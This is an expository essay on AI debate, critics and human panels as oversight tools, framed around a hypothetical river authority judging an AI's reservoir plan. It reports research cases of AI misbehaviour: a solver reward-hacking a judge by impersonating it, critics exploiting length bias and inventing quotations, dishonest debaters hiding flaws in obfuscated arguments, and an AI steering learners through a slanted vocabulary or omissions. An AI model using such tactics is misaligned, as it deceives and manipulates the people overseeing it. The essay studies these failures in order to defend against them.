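In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people. Each person read two statements, one true and one false, about one of ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life, and picked the more believable one. About half started with a mistaken view of the general subject. In the main debate condition, people then read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. The researchers also had weaker AI models judge debates.

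| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People became more accurate after a debate, but after a consultancy they became only more confident, which is a bad sign for a panel with only one teacher. However, the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The groups finished nine points apart, and with only 80 to 90 people in each, that gap could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that debate improves accuracy than that it works better than consultancy. Even after a debate, people were right only 57.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

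The AI judges gained little overall, and some got worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models probably knew many of the facts already. By that reasoning, the river panel should have more to gain, since it knows almost nothing about the release schedule.

### How style and speaking order affect the verdict

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater can win votes without a better case. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both worked from the same facts and were told not to invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. Some versions relied on first impressions, and others added length, jargon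 or logical fallacies. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

Each of 369 people judged one debate, with a bonus for naming the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four techniques had similar estimated effects, but there were too few judges to confirm each one separately. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have a smaller effect, although a debater trained to win would also keep what works.

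When asked afterwards, only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side, and only 11% identified the technique. Those who identified the side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the manipulation may have protected them, but people may also find it easier to call a side biased after voting against it.

People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. This is only a correlation, but the river authority could easily ask panel members which measurement their verdict rests on.

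Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the first two may have been easier. By contrast, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that an AI judge favoured the second speaker in all but one of their match-ups between models. Because the evidence conflicts, the authority can't correct for order by assuming a fixed advantage, which is another reason to vary the order between learners.

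### Does it help to have several judges?

Carro and colleagues (2026) also combined the votes of people in small groups. The groups' majority verdicts rose from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. People who discussed the debate with other judges did not become more accurate; they were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

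Larger panels of AI judges were not reliably better than small ones. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges tended to move towards the majority view, especially when it was wrong. Those in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9% in three-judge panels where most members had started from a correct belief.

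Carro and colleagues call these results preliminary, but the results fit the earlier point that a panel gains little from adding judges who make similar errors. They also support having panel members record a verdict before any discussion, and they give the authority no reason to require unanimity.

### When is a critic worth hearing?

A critic can help only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge uses it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this with programming problems and visual puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. A critic, free to agree or disagree, then gave its opinion, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right.

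In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher after hearing both the proposer and the critic than after hearing the proposer alone. In the other two pairings, adding the critic made no difference. The score gave equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion without testing it. One of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when given only the proposer's argument, but in 16% to 31% when given a critic's argument as well. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent in every pairing, so the experiment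 can't show which matters more.

The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit. Further rounds of rebuttal left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. On the programming problems, a second adviser arguing for its own answer did not provide the same benefit as a critic.

The river authority could run a similar check before it relies on a counter-teacher. It could give the panel and the counter-teacher past plans with known results and see whether the counter-teacher is better than the panel at spotting the bad ones. It could also watch whether panel members test the counter-teacher's figures or just repeat them.

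The researchers describe most of the judges' mistakes on the visual puzzles as inheriting the proposer's frame. The critic helped by suggesting a different rule or by pointing to a grid that the proposer's rule got wrong. A counter-teacher does something similar with a rival vocabulary. But while the example grids can show that a rule is wrong, no comparable example can show the panel that "wasted release" is the wrong way to divide up the water.

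### What happens when debaters train to win?

Elasky and colleagues used debaters with no training in debate, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained theirs (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one AI's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judging AI's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

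They first trained a model to solve mathematics problems to the satisfaction of a weaker AI judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Among other tricks, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. The researchers then added a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge now stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and it no longer collapsed afterwards. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

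(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The critic also exploited the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply improved the weaker judge's verdicts, so rebuttals may help a weak judge more than Elasky and colleagues' results suggest. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

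Two of these findings are problems for anyone hiring a counter-teacher. First, the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. A counter-teacher who is paid for winning is similarly unlikely to stay fair just because they were asked to, which strengthens the case for penalties. Second, 150 words may be enough to point out a faulty step in a proof but not to teach a panel to use "recharge" and "outflow", so a counter-teacher needs the freedom to write at length, which these critics abused.

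### Arguments too long to check

Debate can also fail when the critic is honest and knows that the other side is wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, but finding them is extraordinarily hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there are no factors below some number *X* and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which. If the honest debater examines one half, the dishonest debater splits it again. Almost every small claim the judge inspects will be true.

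The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest arguments can also be long. When Barnes and Christiano broke down honest arguments about physics puzzles into simple claims, one reached about 30 claims before they had written out half of it. Small doubts about each claim add up in a long argument. If an argument needs 100 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 37%.

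An expert avoids this by using concepts that shorten the argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that her trust in those concepts may come from experience she can't turn into steps a layperson could check. This is a good reason to teach the river panel new concepts instead of breaking the plan into thousands of small claims. But a shorter argument depends more on whoever chose the concepts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial solution for arguments made of small claims. One AI, the prover, divides its main claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives a probability for each without having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it says is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim. At the end a person judges a claim small enough to check, and the prover's reward for that round is

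*a* × (*t* − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimator's probability, and *t* is 1 if the person accepts the claim and 0 if not. The value of *a* is 1 if the prover objects that *p* is too low, −1 if it objects that *p* is too high, and 0 if it does not object.

Suppose one of four subclaims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 the fourth time:

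0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

The prover does no better by saying that 75% is too high. Hiding the flaw from both sides therefore does not help the prover, and the estimator can still report that the four subclaims are not all true.

To be sure of winning, an honest prover must know the answer to every subclaim it uses, and its argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. In a stable argument, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

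Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds do. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance that the majority is wrong. For an argument in which all 100 steps must hold, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong, if no two steps were ever wrong at once.

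If an argument isn't stable, the honest estimator can still defeat a false claim, but the procedure may also reject a true one. A reservoir plan that depends on every month's release going right could be rejected for this reason even if it is excellent. This result is a theorem rather than an experimental finding. The estimator's work grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so the prover can use only a few at a time.

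### When the debaters disagree about the terms

The closest thing to steering in this research comes from debates between people. In 2019, a team at OpenAI had one person defend the right answer to a physics puzzle and another defend a wrong one. One puzzle asked what happens to the water level when a floating block of ice containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Early debates missed this target even when very able judges spent about an hour on them.

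*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that a debater could gain control of how the question was framed. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down misleadingly and then made claims that were each true. The honest debater seemed to do worse when limited to attacking this case than when building their own. The team therefore had both sides present a case and attack the other's. This supports letting a counter-teacher propose its own vocabulary.

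Narrowing a debate to one disputed claim doesn't help when every claim is true. Barnes and Christiano also let the debaters argue about which answer is better, given everything said in the round. With the same option, a counter-teacher could accept the AI's figures and still argue against the plan.

Dishonest debaters could also exploit words with two meanings, for example by using "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one step and the ice plus its air bubble in the next. The team's remedy was to cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater, which has no information about which step is under attack. Human debaters have to imitate this with elaborate rules, but an AI is easy to copy. The river authority could save a copy of the AI as soon as it has written its briefing, then ask the copy whether "wasted release" includes water that refills wells. That would expose a shifting definition, but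 not a slanted one that the AI uses consistently. This evidence is also informal, since Barnes and colleagues describe what they noticed in their own debates and give no accuracy figures.

They also avoided puzzles with more than one defensible answer. Most of the other experiments likewise used questions with a known answer, such as who committed a crime or whether a program works, and the two sides largely agreed on what the question meant. A counter-teacher disputes the terms themselves. Prover-estimator debate wouldn't settle that dispute, because it ends with a person judging one small claim. If the claim is that a lower release in May reduces waste, someone who has learned the AI's definition will correctly say yes.

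*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes replacing adversarial persuasion with a cooperative process that reduces a disagreement to simpler points a weak judge can check. The cooperative process has the same limit, because checking those points cannot settle what counts as waste.

The 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues are an exception because they used 145 moral and opinion questions with no agreed answer. When the AI debaters were told about a judge whose outlook conflicted with their own, they often chose to defend the side that would suit the judge. The actual judge, an AI with no assigned outlook, picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time regardless of which models were debating, so its own leanings probably mattered more than the arguments. Without agreed answers, the experiments could not show whether debate improved the judge's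 verdicts.

The findings about style and failing to check a critic's claims probably apply to the river panel, because its members will also hear rival advocates. The gains in accuracy are much less certain to apply.

### An experiment on rival vocabularies

A direct test of a counter-teacher would need disputed terms and a way to tell which verdicts are right. A simulated river could provide both. Researchers would write good and bad plans and run each through the simulator to find its effects on water supply, wells and ground level. A separate group of people would see all the effects in plain terms and vote on each plan. The majority verdict would count as the right one, and the researchers would drop any plan with a close vote.

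An AI teacher would then try to win approval for every plan. It could choose its own concepts but could say nothing that the simulator contradicts. The bad plans would include cases of both misdescription and omission. The researchers would divide new learners at random into four groups:

| Group | First lesson | Second lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI teacher's | None |
| 2 | The AI teacher's | More from the same teacher |
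| 3 | The AI teacher's | A critic limited to the teacher's concepts |
| 4 | The AI teacher's | A critic free to teach its own concepts |

The most important comparison is between groups 3 and 4. If learners in group 4 reject more of the bad plans than those in group 3 without rejecting more of the good ones, the rival vocabulary has helped. If they reject more of both, the critic has only made them suspicious. Group 2 shows whether any second lesson would have done as well.

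To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of bad plans rejected, the researchers would need about 170 people in each of groups 3 and 4 to judge one bad plan each. They would need a similar number to judge good plans. These groups would be larger than those in Carro and colleagues' study, but an online experiment could easily recruit that many people. The lessons would have to be much longer than a typical debate, because learners must be able to use a concept before anyone can test whether it has swayed their judgment.

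## Can learners find the weak points by raising their own objections?

A panel member who draws her water from a well doesn't need a counter-teacher to tell her that wells matter. She knows it before the AI's first lesson, and the danger is that she will stop thinking about it afterwards. Letting her question the AI may not be enough, since people in Carro and colleagues' study became more confident but no more accurate after a consultancy. The river authority can instead collect learners' concerns before the AI has had any chance to influence them, then check what became of each one:

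1. Before any teaching, each learner works alone and writes down what matters to her about the reservoir and what could go wrong if the authority changed its releases.
2. The AI teaches its concepts.
3. Each learner writes a new list in her own words, without looking at the old one.
4. The AI answers every concern on either list in the terms the learner used. If it needs one of its own concepts, it has to explain what that concept means for the thing she named.
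5. A third party, the recorder, notes which early concerns disappeared and whether the AI answered them or only renamed them.

### The member who stopped mentioning wells

Suppose one member's first list has four items: enough water in a dry year, wells, boats on the lake, and building work closing the road over the dam. After the lesson she writes only "guaranteed yield in a long drought" and "are the wasted release figures right?" The recorder's notes might look like this:

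| Early concern | On the second list? | The AI's reply | Recorder's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough water in a dry year | Yes, as "guaranteed yield" | Customers get 12% more water in a dry year | Answered |
| Road closure | No | The plan changes only the releases and needs no building work | Answered |
| Wells | No | Wasted release falls by 20 million cubic metres a year | Renamed |
| Boats on the lake | No | None | Dropped |

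She was right to forget about the road, because she had learned that nobody would build anything. A missing concern therefore isn't proof of steering. The recorder can check whether the AI answered a concern or only renamed it by asking whether the reply would still be true if the learner's fear came true. Wasted release would fall by 20 million cubic metres whether the water came out of the wells or out of the flow to the sea, so she can't learn from this reply what would happen to the wells. An answer in her terms would be that the water soaking down to the wells would fall from 20 million cubic metres a year to 6 million.

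People also forget things for no particular reason, so the authority could have a few people write both lists with an unrelated lesson in between. If a fifth of their early concerns are also missing from the second list, the authority shouldn't blame the AI's teaching for a loss of that size.

Writing the first list may do little for the member's own judgment, just as forming a view first didn't protect the investors in Barron and Fries's experiment. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, had 398 people write an essay about the four-day week and then judge eight AI-written passages, half of them flawed. In one group, the AI would not write any text for people until they had stated a position and an argument for it. This group spotted about as many flaws as people who had an ordinary chatbot from the start. When they did spot a flaw, they correctly identified whether it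 was misreported evidence or bad reasoning 90.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the chatbot group. So a panel member who has thought for herself may be better at explaining what is wrong with a claim, but no better at noticing that something is wrong. The early list is mainly useful as a record that somebody else can compare with what she writes after the lesson.

### How much people leave out

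A concern is protected only if somebody wrote it in the record, and people leave out many. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked 62 MBA students to list everything that mattered in choosing a business school. The students listed 7.4 objectives on average. They then saw a list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones and marked those that matched something they had already written. On average, they ticked 6.0 objectives that matched their own lists and another 7.6 that they had not listed. When they ranked the objectives, 71% had originally left out at least one of their own top five, and 10% had left out the most important one.

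More time hardly helped. In another of the studies, 28 students about to choose a summer internship had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to ask other people. On average, they still came up with only 6.8 of their objectives and recognized 7.9 more.

Bond and colleagues found the same thing in a real company. In the 1990s, Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the aims of Seagate Software, a new firm assembled from about a dozen others. Their combined list had 39 objectives, and the managers agreed that it represented what the firm wanted. The average executive had mentioned only 36% of the objectives.

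This is a good reason to pool the panel's lists. If each of nine members had an independent 36% chance of thinking of a given concern, the chance that all nine would miss it is

0.64⁹ ≈ 0.018, or about 2%.

But some concerns are much less likely to occur to people than others. Three of Seagate's 39 objectives came from a single executive each. One of these was being a good corporate citizen, the only objective that concerned society at large, even though the interviews had covered that subject. A river panel may overlook harm to outsiders just as easily. If only one member has a well and the lesson makes her forget it, the panel loses that concern.

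### Did the list put ideas into people's heads?

The students may have ticked some objectives just because those objectives sounded sensible, which would exaggerate how much the students had forgotten. Bond and colleagues partly tested this in the internship study. About five days later, they asked the students to rate the importance of every objective they had ticked, from 1 to 9, and added a bogus one, "allows me to mentor other employees", which no student had mentioned. The bogus objective scored 2.9 on average, while the objectives that students had recognized scored 6.8 and those they had thought of themselves 7.4.

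The students clearly didn't call everything important. But this was only one item, and it wasn't on the list they ticked, so we can't tell from the ratings how many other unimportant objectives they would have accepted there. The number of missed objectives also depends on how finely the researchers divided the list, just as job security gained weight in Weber and colleagues' experiment when it was split into two items. The top-five result is harder to dismiss, because students are unlikely to rank an objective that high merely because it sounds sensible.

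The students were also generous when matching their own words to the printed ones, which probably made their lists look too complete. One student counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for "helps me make good networking contacts". A panel member who decides for herself whether "wells" survived the lesson might similarly accept "local effects" as a match. It would be safer to have two recorders who haven't taken the lesson compare the lists separately.

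Bond and colleagues did not test whether people with fuller lists make better decisions. A fuller list at least gives the river panel more questions to ask the AI.

### How to get a longer list

*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports later experiments on ways to help people identify their objectives. After 295 MBA students had listed an average of 6.4 objectives each for an internship, they got a second chance to add more. Some students only reviewed their lists. The rest first read a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives and that the missing ones matter just as much as those listed.

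| Instruction | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 |

The students considered the additions about as important as their original objectives. Without a warning, only a fifth of the students added anything, which suggests that people mostly stop because they think they have finished. Category headings may help because people tend to stay within one part of a problem. When Bond and colleagues sorted the objectives from their earlier studies into four groups, people had listed many from one group and hardly any from another. However, the headings' small advantage over the warning alone could be due to chance.

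Seeing examples first led people to miss more objectives. In a separate experiment with 158 students, those who saw four sample objectives before writing their lists later recognized an average of 10.8 that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. The experiment with students is the best evidence for collecting concerns before the lesson. "Guaranteed yield" and "wasted release" are in effect two examples of what a panel might care about, and anyone who sees them first may find it harder to think of others.

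Bond and colleagues recommend that people list their objectives, then try to double the number, before talking to anyone else. The river authority could follow this advice and add headings such as "people in the town", "people downstream" and "the valley in twenty years". It should write the headings itself, because a teacher that chose them could influence which objectives it lists.

### Considering the opposite and imagining failure

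Listing objectives mainly brings out what people want. To find out what could go wrong, the authority can ask learners to argue against the conclusion they are leaning towards. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite reduced their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that the technique can also work for experts, who were less influenced by a suggested number when they listed reasons why it was inappropriate.

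It is less clear why this works. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two possible explanations: people may settle on a view between the two possibilities, or they may become less certain and move toward the middle. Either would make a panel less enthusiastic about good plans as well as bad ones. As with a vocabulary or a counter-teacher, the authority should try the exercise on past plans first.

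A *premortem* is a more vivid version in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, citing a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study did not assess the quality of the reasons. A longer list of reasons is still useful to a recorder, but it may not contain the right one.

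Later tests have had mixed results. Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an influenza outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its drawbacks, which is an improvement only if they had been overconfident. *Improving Planning* reports a test of actual performance, in which teams drawn from 52 Army cadets completed six field exercises. The teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less on their original ideas when they used a premortem than when they used a standard military review, and they took no longer. But when 72 individuals assessed plans for an engineering task, a premortem did not produce significantly more reasons or solutions than asking about the worst case. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) noted that few controlled, randomized experiments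 had tested ways of evaluating plans.

These exercises also depend on how the question is worded. Someone who has just learned the AI's concepts and considers the opposite of "this plan reduces wasted release" will wonder whether the reduction is real, but will not question the word "wasted". A better question would be something like "It is twenty years from now, and people in the valley wish you had said no. What happened?"

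### Can an AI draw out the objections?

Researchers have begun to test AI systems that prompt people to think critically, including about plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to name an assumption behind one of the steps. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

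People who named assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and those who imagined a failed step accepted them most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who did no exercise. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the order reversed, and people who named assumptions gave less accurate feedback than those who did no exercise. The study therefore doesn't establish that either prompt helps. People still thought the question about a failed step was more helpful, so the authority shouldn't choose an exercise by asking the panel which it prefers.

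For the reservoir, asking about failed steps would also miss the main problem, which is that the wells would run dry even if every release went as planned.

Other systems ask open questions. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), a study of a programming assistant, nine participants said the assistant's questions raised considerations they had not thought of, although some participants found some of the questions irrelevant. Users gave similar reports in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026), which describes systems that make people contribute their own thoughts before giving them more help. These reports show that users found the questions useful, but not that the questions uncovered the most important considerations.

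Some evidence suggests that questions work better than explanations. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people identified flawed statements better when an AI phrased its feedback as questions. The paper's own chatbot finds weak points in a student's essay and asks about them without supplying answers, often quoting the relevant passage. In a trial with 65 secondary-school students, about 40% improved their essays. Students who used this chatbot talked more about ideas than those with an ordinary one (56% compared with 44%), but the trial was too small to show much about the effect on their writing.

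Quoting members' own words is a good idea for the river panel. A questioner AI could read only a member's first list and ask, "You wrote 'wells'. What do you think happens to them in a dry August?" The questioner should not be the AI that wrote the plan or have read that AI's briefing, because it may then ask about wasted release instead of what the member wrote.

### Objections in the teacher's words

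The central weakness of this test is that people who have learned a vocabulary tend to phrase their objections in it. Someone who asks "Are the wasted release figures right?" still accepts that the water is wasted. A panel could raise thirty such objections and look very sceptical without ever questioning the category. The recorder should therefore separately count the objections that don't depend on any concept from the lesson.

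Having the AI help people write their objections would make this worse. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a system in which a person and an AI together write a story about a policy risk affecting that person. People supplied the emotions and the first-person perspective, while the AI supplied the concrete details and structure. During development, people given only an abstract scenario asked what to write about, so the researchers had the AI write a personalized opening. Panel members who struggle to imagine a failed reservoir plan would welcome the same help, but then the AI would be deciding what failure looks like. Su and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which an opinionated writing assistant shifted both what people wrote and the views they reported afterwards.

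The authority could forbid members from using the AI's terms in the second list and ask them to write for a neighbour who missed the lesson. This helps, but people can keep a concept while avoiding its name. A member who writes "water that does nobody any good" is still thinking about wasted release.

Objections written before the lesson are free of the AI's influence, but the people who wrote them didn't yet understand the plan, so leaving out the second list wouldn't solve the problem. The well owner couldn't have asked about the May release before she knew about it. To get both independence and understanding, the recorder can hand back her first list after the lesson and ask what she now thinks the plan would do to each item. She can then use what the AI taught her to investigate something the AI never mentioned. She might work out that the plan holds back water in the months when her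 well normally refills, which is a serious objection that she couldn't have made before the lesson and might not have thought of afterward without the list.

This works only for concerns that somebody had at the start. Unless one of the nine has seen cracks in a neighbour's walls, neither list will include the sinking ground. Finding it requires a way to search for problems nobody has mentioned.

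## How can anyone look for a consideration that nobody has mentioned?

An omission is harder to find than a misdescription because it leaves no suspicious word to ask about. The AI's briefing has no term for the sinking ground.

Judging the plan in other vocabularies may not help, because a new description keeps any gaps in the information it draws on. Suppose the hydrologists work from the full release schedule and an independent river model that tracks water but not the clay under the valley. They can divide "wasted release" into water that reaches the wells and water that reaches the sea, but they can't discover the sinking ground from the model. If the farmers and lawyers use the same model, the panel will have three descriptions that look independent but all leave out the sinking ground.

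### The car that would not start

People leave many of their own concerns out when they make a list, and they are also poor at noticing gaps in someone else's. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe their experiment, published in 1978, on noticing such gaps. They used a fault tree, a diagram that divides the ways something can fail into branches. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems".

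College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, while others saw a version without three of the named branches. The instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. Students who noticed what was missing should therefore have moved its share into "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

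| Group | Missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", shorter tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column adds together what people with the full tree gave to "other" and to the missing branches. The mechanics' figure for "other" reached about half of what it should have been. Measured as a rise from 6.0%, they made 41% of the necessary correction:

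(21.5 − 6.0) / (44.1 − 6.0) ≈ 0.41

The students made only 16% of it in one version and 28% in the other. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't correct fully. In a follow-up by Slovic and colleagues, people who saw a shorter tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. A short list of dangers could similarly make the reservoir plan look safer.

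Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people might judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind (availability), be unsure which branch it belongs to, or assume that a professional-looking tree is complete. They found that availability was the general problem and that unclear categories added to it. Trust in the tree explained none of the effect. This suggests that telling the river panel to be suspicious of the AI's list won't help much unless something also brings the missing items to mind.

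The original experiment included no check on why cars really fail to start, so it shows that the groups' estimates conflict but not which group was closer to the truth. Fox and Clemen found that people lean towards an even split among categories, which could explain part of the difference. People with the full tree may have given too much weight to rare causes such as mischief. Either way, whoever draws up the list of dangers influences how likely each one seems.

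### Checklists from past failures

A checklist can remind people of considerations they don't recall on their own. Slovic and colleagues collected ways experts had overlooked routes to disaster, and several of these oversights are easy to turn into questions about a reservoir.

| What experts overlooked | Example | Question for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, cumulative harm | Scientists were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems | What would build up over twenty years of these releases? |
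| How people respond to protection | Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains, so average yearly losses rose even though floods became rarer | What will people do differently if they expect more water in dry years? |
| How the parts of a system interact | The designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realize that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls | What else depends on the water that the plan holds back? |
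| One event that defeats several safeguards | A single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant | Could one drought empty the reservoir and the wells together? |

The first question is the most likely to uncover the sinking ground, but only if someone answering it knows that clay compacts when it dries out. A more specific checklist would work better, and the authority could make one by asking other river authorities what went wrong after they changed their releases. Some of them may have seen the ground sink.

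A checklist of this kind contains only failures that somebody has recorded. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people living on flood plains had trouble imagining floods worse than any they had experienced. If the AI's plan is new in some important way, it may fail in a way that isn't on the checklist.

Mentioning a danger can also make it seem more likely than it is. Slovic and colleagues give the example of biologists in the 1970s who publicly raised the remote risk of genetically altered organisms escaping from laboratories. The speculation grew until much of the debate treated the danger as real. The authority should therefore try to estimate the size of each new consideration before presenting it to the panel. For example, the panel would learn more from "the ground could sink by up to 30 centimetres near the river, and by less than one centimetre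 in the town" than from "the ground could sink".

### Who is affected and has not spoken?

The authority can also look for people rather than problems. It can use a map to list everyone who uses the river or owns something on land that its water reaches, cross off the groups whose concerns are already on record, and approach the rest. A gas company with pipes under the valley may never have heard of the reservoir plan, but it may know where the ground has bent its pipes.

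The list should come from the map because the AI's briefing mentions only the authority's customers. Some of those affected can't answer, such as fish and people who will move to the valley in twenty years, so the authority would have to appoint someone to speak for them.

The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a handbook by the analyst Richards Heuer, gives similar advice for explaining foreign events. Heuer warns that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and that an analyst can't choose the right explanation if she never thought of it. He recommends that people with different backgrounds brainstorm possible explanations first and weigh the evidence for them later. Separating the two stages would also help the river panel, because a gas engineer may keep quiet about bent pipes if the panel is already arguing about guaranteed yield.

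### How much belongs under "everything else"?

The authority can also ask panel members how much of the risk they think comes from causes that nobody has named. A high estimate is a reason to keep searching, but the fault-tree results suggest that a low one is weak evidence that little is missing, because people underestimate the share due to causes they aren't shown.

The authority can measure how badly its own panel underestimates this share by hiding something it already knows about. Suppose learners with the full list of dangers put 20% of the risk on dry wells and 10% on everything else. Other learners get the same list without the wells. They should put 30% on everything else. If they put only 15% there, just a quarter of the missing risk has moved:

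(15 − 10) / 20 = 0.25

Then a panel that sees the full list and puts 10% on everything else is probably too optimistic, though we can't infer the right figure from this.

Specialists may be overconfident too. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

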